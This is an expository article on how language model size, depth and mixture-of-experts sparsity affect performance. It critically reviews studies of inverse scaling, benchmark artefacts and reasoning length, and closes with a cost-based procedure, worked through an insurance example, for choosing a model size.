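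The researchers conclude that the number of layers must grow linearly with the number of steps, and support this with a theorem:

L ≥ k/(8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k is the number of steps, p is the number of bits in each stored value, d is the width and H is the number of attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention step. The theorem assumes that the pattern of attention does not depend on the person in the question, and it covers only the worst case, since some sets of relations allow shortcuts. It also barely constrains models of realistic size. For the model in the experiment, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the theorem's minimum depth for a four-step question is a tiny fraction of one layer. The layer-by-layer experiments are much better evidence that real models need depth for these questions.

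These results apply only to answers without written working. A model that writes down the instructor's name can read it back and use all its layers again for the next step. The experiments also used artificial facts and at most four steps. Moderately larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, still needed much more data for longer chains.

### How much models use their later layers

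A deep model can perform long chains of operations, but ordinary training may not teach it to do so. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens, though it did affect the prediction of the next token. The researchers concluded that these layers mostly refine the next-token probabilities. The model did not rely more on its later layers for harder mathematics problems or questions with more steps.

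They also compared two separately trained Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. When they tried to predict the vectors in each layer of the larger model from those in each layer of the smaller one, the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. The larger model seemed to spread similar work over more layers. Depth still appears useful, because among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, the deeper ones scored higher even after adjusting for other differences in scale.

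Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point at which a model's layers stop revising earlier results and start reinforcing them. On school mathematics, this point was 75% of the way through the post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, 69% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion. It came no later in models trained in long written reasoning. However, by another measure, based on when the final top predictions begin to appear, the point was 86% of the way through the smallest model and 95% through the largest. The 1.5 and 7 billion parameter models both have 28 layers, so the larger one's extra parameters come from other changes, mainly greater width.

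Other research suggests that some models do adapt their use of depth to the difficulty of the problem. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues gave models of up to 14 billion parameters short family stories and asked how two people were related, a question that took 2 to 10 steps to work out. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, signs of the right answer appeared several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Models with further training on the task used their depth more adaptively, especially when that training did not have to preserve their general language ability.

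Unused depth seems to be partly a result of training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models that started shallow and gained layers during training made more use of their later layers than ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters did. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps. Yao and colleagues' model fits the same pattern, because its training questions required it to combine facts in sequence.

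Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to measure what extra depth contributes to text prediction. They replaced the single size term of the scaling law with separate terms for width m and depth ℓ:

L = A/m^0.98 + B/ℓ^1.2 + C/D^0.30 + E

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, C and E are constants. The fit used about 200 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs and had an average error of 0.4%. Since both size exponents are close to 1, doubling the width roughly halves the first term and doubling the depth roughly halves the second. Doubling the width quadruples the parameter count, while doubling the depth only doubles it. With four times as many parameters, a designer could therefore cut the width term to about half or the depth term to about a quarter. The better choice depends on how large each term is.

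Liu and colleagues suggest that most middle layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging, much as repeated measurements do. If so, extra layers would lower the loss without enabling longer chains of reasoning. The depth exponent is uncertain by 0.3 either way, and the averaging explanation relies partly on experiments with much simpler networks. Neither the formula nor the research on later layers gives reason to think that extra depth makes predictions worse.

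### Experts as storage

Adding experts increases total parameters while leaving width, depth and the number of active parameters unchanged. This should help more with tasks that depend on storage, such as factual recall, than with tasks that require a lot of processing per token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for one-layer transformers.

Their reasoning task is to decide whether a path of exactly two links connects two points in a network. An example is deciding from a list of direct flights whether a passenger can get from one airport to another with exactly one change. In a one-layer model, the attention step must pack all the relevant flights into one vector before an expert processes it. If the vector is too short to hold the information, no expert can recover what is missing. The researchers proved that a dense model can solve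 the task if its width equals the number of airports, while a model with experts fails below a certain width, however many experts it has.

The same result holds when both models have equal total parameters. Parameters grow with the square of the width, so a model with K experts must be narrower than a dense model by a factor of √K to have the same total. With 1,000 airports, the dense model needs a width of at most 1,000, and a model with 64 experts and the same total has a width of 125. By the theorem, the expert model is too narrow once K exceeds some multiple of (log N)², where N is the length of the input, but the theorem does not specify the multiple. It also does not cover models that have many layers or write out intermediate steps, which can handle the problem in stages.

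Pure memorisation instead favours models with experts. To memorise n arbitrary examples, a dense model needs about n parameters and uses all of them for each example. A model with experts also needs about n in total, but it can send each example to the expert that stores it, so it uses only about √(nm) parameters per example, where m is its width. For a million examples and a width of 100, that is roughly 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

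Jelassi and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with 12-layer models. The largest invented phone book a model could memorise depended on its total parameters, and a model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points, extra experts helped little but extra width helped consistently.

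They then trained larger models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. On questions about world knowledge, models with experts matched dense models with the same total number of parameters. They did worse on common-sense and mathematics tests, although this is a demanding comparison because the dense models used far more computation per token. Among models that predicted text equally well, the two designs were about equal at reasoning, and the models with experts were better at recall. In mathematics, the larger models with experts had a bigger gap between their scores on training problems and on new ones, which suggests they relied more on memorised solutions.

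### A peak in mathematics scores

Jelassi and colleagues found that extra experts brought little improvement in reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that they could make it worse. They trained a large set of models on the same 125 billion tokens, made up of 43 billion from web text, 32 billion from mathematics, 49 billion from scientific and reference works and 1 billion from code. All the main models had 16 layers. The researchers varied three other properties:

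- the width, which was 512, 1,024 or 2,048;
- the number of experts in each layer, from 8 to 256;
- the number of experts that processed each token, which was 2, 4, 8 or 16.

Adding experts lowered the loss on both the training text and held-out text of the same kind. Scores also rose steadily on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSM-Plus, a set of variations on them, scores rose and then fell.

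The decline depended on how many parameters were active. Making a model sparser, so that each token used a smaller share of the experts, still helped with mathematics when few parameters were active, but denser models did better when many were. Among models with equal training loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematics. Increasing the number of experts per token only after training did not bring a lasting improvement.

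Nakamura and colleagues also trained another set of models mainly on Python code, and two programming tests showed the same peak and decline. So did mathematics tests on models with 32 layers. But the division between memory and reasoning is less clear than these results suggest. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of memory, while Jelassi and colleagues include it among the common-sense tests on which extra experts helped less.

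Two common ways to improve reasoning raised scores overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than those near the peak. One was reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems, in which the model tried each problem several times and learned from the better attempts. The other was to generate 128 answers to each test problem and take the most common one.

Further tests weaken this result somewhat. Generating more answers gradually reduced the decline in models that used eight experts for each token, but worsened it in models that used two. When the researchers removed material related to GSM8K from the pre-training text, the peak remained in the base models, with or without voting, but the pattern changed after reinforcement learning. They left the reason for this change to later research.

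### Too many experts or too little text

Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which is about 6.25 billion total parameters for a corpus of 125 billion tokens. Because the corpus was fixed and the experts shared its tokens, adding experts lowered both the number of tokens per parameter and the amount of text each expert saw.

The table shows how quickly both quantities fall for models with a width of 2,048 that use two experts per token. It includes only the expert parameters, about 400 million per expert across the 16 layers, and assumes that tokens are spread evenly among the experts.

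| Experts per layer | Total parameters | Tokens per parameter | Tokens seen by each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 billion | 39 | 31 billion |
| 16 | 6.4 billion | 19 | 16 billion |
| 64 | 26 billion | 4.9 | 3.9 billion |
| 128 | 52 billion | 2.4 | 2.0 billion |

All four models use about 800 million expert parameters for each token. The last one might be worse at mathematics because it has too many experts, or because each expert was trained on too little text. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that with more training text, the best design could have more experts, even for reasoning.

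They did train one model on a trillion tokens, but only with 16 experts. Its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%, and its GSM8K score from 31.8% to 36.3%. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is an estimate of the best model size for a given amount of text. This model had roughly 150, so reasoning can still improve well past 20. The researchers attribute the small gain in mathematics to the larger corpus being mostly general web text. Without a second model with many more experts, this run cannot show whether the peak moves.

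Training settings could also contribute to the decline. The main models all used the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1. Kim and colleagues' dense models showed a reversal at that weight decay until they strengthened it, although here, unlike in that case, the loss on held-out text kept falling. But Nakamura and colleagues found that a lower learning rate gave better mathematics scores at the same training loss, so the best settings may depend on the number of experts. It would be more conclusive to train models with 16 and 128 experts on several amounts of the same mixture of text, with settings tuned for each. If the larger model caught up at mathematics as the text increased, the shortage of text would be the more likely cause of the decline.

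## Reversals that depend on prompts, answer length and averaging

The same set of models can show scores that rise, stay flat or fall with model size, depending on how an experimenter words the prompts, picks the questions and scores the answers. Some reported reversals are therefore due more to the design of the test than to model size.

### Problems on which small models win

Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that large models fail some ordinary test questions because they write too much. The study tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from GSM8K, BoolQ, ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Each model generated up to 512 tokens, always using the most probable next token.

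Hakim defined small models as those with at most 10 billion parameters and large ones as those with at least 70 billion. He counted a problem as inverse scaling if the small models' average accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher than the large models'. This was true of 115 problems (7.7%), on which small models led by 28.4 points on average. Large models led on 715 problems (48.1%).

Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three prompts. The original prompt served as the control. In the brief prompt, Hakim asked for a solution in under 50 words on mathematics problems, and for a letter and one sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions. In the third prompt, Hakim asked for the answer alone.

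| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompt cut the large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy by 26.3 points. On two of the five tests, it put them ahead:

| Test | Problems | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief |
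|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Hakim concludes that large models have better abilities on these problems, which standard prompts hide.

### How large a gap chance would produce

Hakim picked the 115 problems because small models had won on them, so an average lead for small models was guaranteed. To see how large a lead luck could produce, suppose that size has no effect and that every model independently has a probability p of solving a given problem. The gap between the two groups' average accuracies then has a standard deviation of

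√(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of small and large models. Hakim's text gives these as 10 and 11. With p at 50%, the standard deviation is 22 points. Small models would lead by more than 5 points on about 40% of problems, and their average lead on those problems would be 21 points.

Hakim's list has 19 models with at most 10 billion parameters and only four with at least 70 billion. With those groups, the average lead after selection would be 26 points, because luck averages out less among four models. If every model had an 80% chance, the lead would still be about 23 points. Luck and selection could therefore account for most of the reported 28.4 points.

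The calculation assumes that models make mistakes independently, but related models share mistakes, which makes a group's average vary more and would raise the lead expected by chance. The four largest models on the list are all versions of Llama 3, while the small models come from many families, so the comparison of sizes is partly a comparison of Llama with other families. Llama did worst of the four main families on these problems. Hakim's significance tests do not resolve this, because they compare the two groups on problems already selected because the groups differed on them.

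Selection also affects the experiment with short answers. A model that always picks its most probable token should give the same answer when it receives the same prompt again, so the control condition preserves any luck in the original results. A new wording can change the answers, so that luck need not carry over. In the example with 19 small and four large models and p at 50%, the small models would average 54% on the selected problems and the large ones 29%. With a new prompt, both would return to 50%, so the large models would rise 21 points and the small ones would fall 4. Hakim reports a rise of 26.3 points and a fall of 3.1, and treats this asymmetry as important evidence that verbosity causes the errors.

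However, luck in picking the problems cannot explain the whole gain. Two of the four "large" models in this experiment, Qwen2.5 32B and DeepSeek 67B, fall below the paper's own cutoff of 70 billion parameters. If Hakim applied the cutoff consistently, their answers played no part in picking the problems. But Hakim chose the four large models partly because they showed a strong tendency to overthink, so the models, like the problems, were selected by outcome. That selection is why the control gap was 44.2 points in this experiment and 28.4 in the full study, and why Hakim describes the 67% reduction in the gap as an upper bound. The paper gives two conflicting lists of the seven models, though both include the 32B and 67B models.

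The reversals on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM are likewise weaker evidence than they seem. Large models usually do better on such tests, so if some of their losses were bad luck, a new prompt would tend to restore their lead. The samples are also small. Four models answered 13 GSM8K problems each, so a change of 7.7 points in their accuracy is four answers out of 52. On MMLU-STEM, a change of 15.9 points is seven answers out of 44.

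A stronger test would use the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems. Another option is to pick the problems using one neutral prompt, then measure the gap with a second neutral prompt and with a brief one. Any gain from the brief prompt beyond that from the second neutral prompt would be the effect of asking for brevity.

### What else the short-answer prompt changed

Besides limiting length, the brief prompt told the model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. The control prompt, which contained the question and the word "Answer", did not. A program then searched the response for the chosen letter and marked the response wrong if it found none. A large model that stated the right answer in words, or reached the 512-token limit before giving a letter, could therefore score higher with the brief prompt without reasoning any better.

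Hakim checked 200 randomly sampled responses and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. This is better evidence for the overall scores than for the scores on the 115 problems, because selecting problems on which large models scored badly would also select those on which the program misread their answers.

On BoolQ, the control prompt already told models to answer with only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason. Hakim suggests that brevity did not help because these questions require combining several sentences of a passage. A simpler explanation is that the brief prompt invited a longer answer than the control did. Small models still led by 23.5 points with the yes-or-no instruction, so permission to write at length cannot explain their lead on this test.

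In the study, large models wrote longer answers to the 115 problems, averaging 202 tokens compared with 127 for small models. Newer models also tend to write longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the average length of answers to test questions grows about 2.2-fold a year in models without extended reasoning and fivefold in reasoning models. An experimenter who sets the same token limit for an old small model and a new large one may therefore cut off far more of the large model's answers.

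The answer format can also change the apparent benefit of size. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of 12 models on medical questions, estimates the larger models' advantage at 8.0 to 9.3 points on multiple-choice questions and 12.5 to 14.3 points on questions that require a written answer. These 95% intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the small number of models. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends comparing models separately for each prompt setting and using the same set of prompts for all of them. Hakim's models shared the same prompts, but each condition used only one wording per type of question.

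### Real losses on individual questions

Larger models still do worse on some individual questions after a proper allowance for chance. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) studied five sizes of BERT, an earlier kind of language model that researchers usually train further to classify text. By the usual formula, BERT-Mini has about 3 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and BERT-Large has about 302 million. One test was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

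Comparing a single model of each size was misleading. BERT-Large got 4.5% of questions wrong that the next size down, BERT-Base, got right, and 7% right that BERT-Base got wrong. But two copies of BERT-Base that differed only in the randomness of their further training disagreed on about 8% of questions, even though their overall accuracies differed by 0.1 points.

Zhong and colleagues therefore pre-trained ten models of each size from different random starting points and trained each one further five times. This gave 50 models per size, enough to estimate how often a given size answers each question correctly. To estimate the effect of luck, they also made two mixed groups, each with five small and five large pre-trained models. Neither group had an advantage in size, so any difference between them on a question was chance. For any chosen cutoff,

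share of questions with a real loss ≥ share with an observed loss beyond the cutoff − share with an equal loss between the mixed groups

With a cutoff of 40 points for a loss, BERT-Large did worse than BERT-Mini on 4.22% of questions, while chance produced such a loss on 0.35%. The larger model was therefore truly worse on at least 3.87% of questions, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Between BERT-Base and BERT-Large, the researchers could establish a real loss on only about 1.2%. Wrong or debatable labels were more common among the losses but did not explain all of them, because some of those questions were labeled correctly.

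These models are tiny by current standards and classify text instead of writing it, so the percentages do not apply to chatbots. The same method can be used on chatbots, but training several separate models of each size is expensive. Hakim's 7.7% is not similarly adjusted for chance.

### Averages that stand still

Performance can also change with scale while the average stays flat. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the easy questions, performance rose with scale, fell and then rose again. On the hard ones, it fell and then rose. The early movements roughly cancelled out, so the average barely changed until both groups improved together. Some invented scores show how this works:

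| | Smallest models | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 50% | 60% | 52% | 80% |
| Hard half | 30% | 21% | 29% | 55% |
| Average | 40% | 40.5% | 40.5% | 67.5% |

As models grow, the average score seems to stay flat until it suddenly jumps, which researchers call an emergent ability. Wu and Lo found opposite trends of varying strength on six tests where others had reported such jumps.

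Simple accuracy misses small changes in a model's probabilities, so they used a more sensitive measure, the Target-Conditioned Brier Score:

score = −(1/K) × Σ (q − 1)²

K is the number of questions. For each question, q is the probability the model gives the correct option, divided by the total it gives all the listed options. The score ranges from −1 to 0, and higher is better. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 20%, the wrong options 20% in total, and other words the remaining 60%, q is 0.5 and the score is −0.25. Spreading the probability evenly over four options gives a score of −0.5625.

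Wu and Lo suggest that double descent explains the curve for easy questions and that distractor tasks explain the curve for hard ones. One of their hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave the correct option an average of only 18%. They gave 29% to the option that would be right without the negation, which fits the distractor account. But they also gave 29% to another wrong option, which missing the negation does not explain.

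The way Wu and Lo defined difficulty may have produced some of the early divergence. They called a question easy if models below the point of sudden improvement had done well on it, then plotted the same models' results. Suppose the smallest model gives every option a probability of 25%, while a slightly larger one always gives option A 40% and each of the others 20%. On questions where A is right, the score rises from −0.5625 to −0.36, and on the others it falls to −0.64. Sorting the questions by these results labels the first set "easy" and the second "hard", so the two sets show opposite trends even though the larger model has learned nothing about the subject. One could check for this by sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another.

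The opposite trends helped with forecasting. Wu and Lo used only models too small to show the sudden improvement, fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, and averaged them to predict the accuracy of larger models. On three tests, this predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve did. However, they chose the type of curve for each group of questions after seeing the shapes of the trends, so the forecasts are not a fully independent test.

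The results are evidence that averages can hide opposite trends. They do not establish that parameter count alone causes those trends, because the horizontal axis also shows training compute and the 56 models come from several developers.

### Ceilings, pass-or-fail scores and the logarithmic axis

The scale on which researchers measure performance affects the curve as well. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tested 101 models on problems that a program generates afresh, so that models cannot have memorised the answers. The easy tasks are mostly arithmetic and counting, the medium ones involve number sequences, and the hard ones include Sudoku and other puzzles with many possible solutions. The Qwen3 family has six dense sizes:

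| Parameters | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.2% | 19.9% | 14.5% | 28.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 70.6% | 42.3% | 24.4% | 45.8% |
| 4 billion | 82.2% | 59.5% | 34.3% | 58.6% |
| 8 billion | 82.4% | 60.2% | 36.8% | 59.8% |
| 14 billion | 86.8% | 69.5% | 42.5% | 66.3% |
| 32 billion | 84.4% | 76.4% | 43.4% | 68.1% |

From 14 to 32 billion parameters, the average rises by only 1.8 points, because scores rise by 6.9 points on medium tasks and 0.9 on hard ones but fall by 2.4 on easy ones. A test of arithmetic alone would show inverse scaling, even though number sequences show a clear gain.

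The fall on easy tasks may have little to do with arithmetic, because the share of answers in the requested format also fell, from 99.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 93.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. If every correct answer was in that format, the smaller model was right in 87.4% of its properly formatted answers and the larger model in 90.7%. The true difference may be smaller, because the marking program could accept some answers in other formats. The scores also varied between repeated evaluations, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.2 points, so part of the fall could be noise.

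*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same fall, from 86.5% to 84.1%, and cites it as evidence that scaling can bring negative returns. But the two papers give identical answer lengths and format rates for these models, which suggests that they report the same runs, so the second result should not count as independent confirmation.

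Questions that nearly every model passes or fails also flatten a curve. In Hakim's study, at least 90% of the models solved 17.3% of the problems, and more than 90% failed another 9.8%. These problems show almost nothing about the effect of size, but they still count towards the average. If two models score the same on these problems and differ by 10 points on the other 73%, their overall scores differ by only 7.3 points.

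GPT-5 scored 97.3% on the easy tasks, so Qwen3's plateau there is not a ceiling of this kind. The medium tasks may have a lower limit. Every Qwen3 model and most others, from the weakest to the strongest, gave exactly 92.0% of their answers on those tasks in an accepted format, which looks like a property of the test.

Pass-or-fail scoring can have the opposite effect and turn steady progress into a jump. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time, and solving it with five disks takes at least 31 moves. If a model gets each move right independently with probability r, it completes all 31 with probability r³¹:

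| Accuracy per move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 98% | 53% |
| 99% | 73% |

Srivastava and colleagues found that most open models do well on the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and fail completely with six or more. They conclude that current models lack the systematic tracking and backtracking that such problems require. That may be true, but some of the sudden drop comes from giving no credit for a solution with one wrong move. Six disks need 63 moves, so a model with 99% accuracy per move would solve the whole puzzle 53% of the time.

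Whether improvement appears to level off also depends on the horizontal axis. Srivastava and colleagues describe Qwen3's progress as logarithmic, which would mean an equal gain for each doubling of size. Such a curve appears to level off when size is plotted on a linear scale. For each extra billion parameters, the average score rises by about 16 points between 0.6 and 1.7 billion, but by only 0.1 points between 14 and 32 billion.

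These gains are about 11.7 and 1.5 points per doubling, so progress slows even on a logarithmic axis. The slowdown is uneven, with a gain per doubling of 1.2 points from 4 to 8 billion parameters and 8.0 points from 8 to 14 billion. Someone who tested models only up to 8 billion parameters could have wrongly concluded that progress had levelled off.

### Unknown sizes

Some apparent reversals involve models of undisclosed size. On Srivastava and colleagues' arithmetic test, GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.23% and GPT-4.1 scored 89.88%. The researchers present this as a sign that smaller models can be preferable in practice, but the 0.35-point difference is much smaller than the standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.5. The name suggests that the mini model is smaller, but OpenAI has published neither parameter count. On BeyondBench, the mini model led by about one point on easy tasks but trailed by 0.4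 points on medium tasks and 5.5 on hard ones.

Estimated sizes can also create a trend in favour of larger models. In *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 236 questions on linguistics, logic and literature and scored the answers of 17 models. Parameter count correlated with the average score at r = 0.56 (p = 0.02), but only when the analysis included three proprietary models whose sizes were estimated (Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol). These three scored highest, so their estimated sizes strongly influenced the correlation. Among the 14 models with published sizes, no measure of answer quality was significantly related to size.

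The second result is not evidence that size has no effect. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate one. Two of the 14 were base models that scored under 3%, including DeepSeek V3 Base, which has 671 billion total parameters. Including a model this large that has not learned to answer questions weakens any correlation with size. Its post-trained version scored 40.5%, which shows how much post-training matters.

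### Longer reasoning in a model of fixed size

A model can use more computing power on a question by having more parameters or by writing more reasoning before it answers. The two are easy to confuse when larger models also write more, as they did in Hakim's study. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning both have 14 billion parameters, but the second had further training in long written reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues tested both on BeyondBench:

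| Tasks | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 tokens | Phi-4-reasoning accuracy | Phi-4-reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.9% | 379 | 72.2% | 6,066 |
| Medium | 38.2% | 687 | 61.4% | 8,792 |
| Hard | 28.2% | 1,033 | 36.2% | 6,688 |

The reasoning model did worse on easy tasks and much better on medium ones, at the same size. Its extra training could have changed more than the length of its answers, so length may not explain the whole difference. A token limit can lower the reasoning model's score further. When Srivastava and colleagues limited it to 1,024 tokens on their arithmetic test, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5%.

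*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* comes closer to isolating the effect of length because it varies how long the same model reasons. In one task, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to roughly 85% to 90% as its reasoning grew longer. The researchers found that the models' reasoning reached the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details.

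The researchers tested the effect of length by asking for more or less reasoning. They also let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Because the ranking compares answers to the same question, the drop can't be explained by longer answers belonging to harder questions. But a model may also write more because it has already made a mistake, so asking for more or less reasoning gives better evidence that length causes errors.

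The effect depended on the model and the task. When the distractions were pieces of code, asking OpenAI's o3 for more reasoning improved its accuracy. Longer reasoning also did little harm on standard arithmetic tests. When several models predicted students' grades from their habits, more reasoning led some of them to give less weight to hours of study and more to sleep and stress. Solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

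Because longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, the researchers conclude that increasing model size and increasing reasoning length cause different failures. A study of size therefore needs to hold reasoning length constant or plot a separate curve for each length. Plotting accuracy against the computation used to answer would not separate the two effects, because a dense model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token. By that rule, Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, used about as much computation for its 6,066 tokens on an easy task as a model with 224 billion parameters would use for 379 tokens.

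## Deciding whether a larger model suits a task

Choosing a model for a task means judging whether a larger one would improve the output enough to justify its higher price and slower responses. Published benchmarks can help narrow the choice, but they seldom match the mix of requests in a real task, so a test on the task's own requests is usually more informative. Retrieval, further training or a second model may also bring a smaller model's output up to the same quality for less money.

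### A selection procedure

The choice can follow five steps.

1. List the quality dimensions that the job needs. A help desk may need accuracy, abstention and short replies, while a tool for brainstorming slogans needs variety and can tolerate mistakes.
2. Set a minimum for each dimension before seeing any results. For example, at most 10% of answers may be wrong, and 95% of replies must arrive within five seconds.
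3. Collect real requests and run every size in a family on all of them, several times each. Adjust the prompt for each size beforehand, using a separate set of requests.
4. Compare the sizes request by request, counting how often one succeeds where another fails.
5. Rule out any size that misses a minimum, then add up what errors, abstentions, calls and delay would cost with each of the others.

A buyer can worry less than a researcher about why two sizes of model perform differently. If the larger model does better on the buyer's task only because its maker gave it more post-training, it is still the better product for that task.

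Repeated runs show how consistent a model is, but they do not replace a wide range of requests. Five runs on 100 requests still cover only 100 requests. Checking whether a model meets a minimum standard for a rare and serious error takes an especially large test. If a model makes no such error on 500 requests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without an error.

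### A worked example

Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer customers' questions about their policies. It tests three sizes on 500 past questions. Whenever the model abstains, an employee answers instead, at a cost of $2. These invented results are scaled to 1,000 questions:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 760 | 840 | 880 |
| Wrong | 120 | 60 | 80 |
| Abstains | 120 | 100 | 40 |
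| Price of calls | $0.50 | $2 | $12 |
| Cost of abstentions | $240 | $200 | $80 |

If each wrong answer costs the insurer w dollars, the total is

cost = price of calls + 2 × abstentions + w × wrong answers

This comes to 240.50 + 120w for the small model, 202 + 60w for the medium one and 92 + 80w for the large one.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $360.50 | $262 | $172 |
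| $5.50 | $900.50 | $532 | $532 |
| $20 | $2,640.50 | $1,402 | $1,692 |

The small model is never the best choice. Its calls are $1.50 cheaper than the medium model's, but its extra abstentions alone cost $40. It would also exceed a 10% limit on wrong answers. The medium and large models cost the same when w = (202 − 92)/(80 − 60) = $5.50. Below that, the large model is cheaper because its extra right answers save more in employees' time than its extra errors cost. Above it, the medium model is cheaper, even though it gets fewer questions right.

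Delay can shift this point. If the large model takes six seconds longer to reply and the insurer values each second of a customer's time at one cent, delay adds $60 to the large model's total cost and moves the point to $2.50. The choice also depends on the cost of an abstention. If an abstention cost only 10 cents because customers could easily find the answer themselves, the medium model would be cheaper whatever an error cost.

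In this example, the large model makes more errors because it abstains less. If it instead gave 40 wrong answers and abstained on 80 questions, it would have a lower total penalty than the medium model, however heavily errors were weighted.

The test of 500 questions is also too small to locate the break-even point precisely. The medium model answered 30 questions wrong and the large model 40. Suppose that 15 of these questions were the same, so that 15 others defeated only the medium model and 25 only the large one. The difference of 10 errors then has a standard error of about √(15 + 25) = 6.3, which gives a 95% interval from 2 fewer errors to 22 more for the large model. With the other figures fixed, the break-even point could be anywhere above about $2.50, or the large model might be cheaper at any error cost. With 2,000 questions and the same rates, the interval for the break-even point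 would narrow to about $3.40 to $14.

Comparing the models question by question makes the estimate more precise. If the insurer treated the results as two separate samples, the standard error would be 8.1, and the insurer would need about 60% more questions to be as precise.

### Reliability when the request varies

Users ask for the same thing in many ways, and a model that passes one version of a request may fail another. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A language model wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added a further requirement that did not conflict with the original, and three slightly changed the requirement or the task. A model got credit for a prompt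 only if it passed the original and all nine variants.

The researchers also gave four models each original prompt ten times and counted how often all ten attempts passed:

| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, all ten attempts | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
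| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

Repeating a prompt therefore reveals only part of a model's unreliability. The comparison between repeated prompts and variants is inexact, because some variants are harder than the original, and because the model sampled tokens at random on the repeated attempts but always chose the most probable token on the variants. A buyer can similarly test a model on several real phrasings of each common request.

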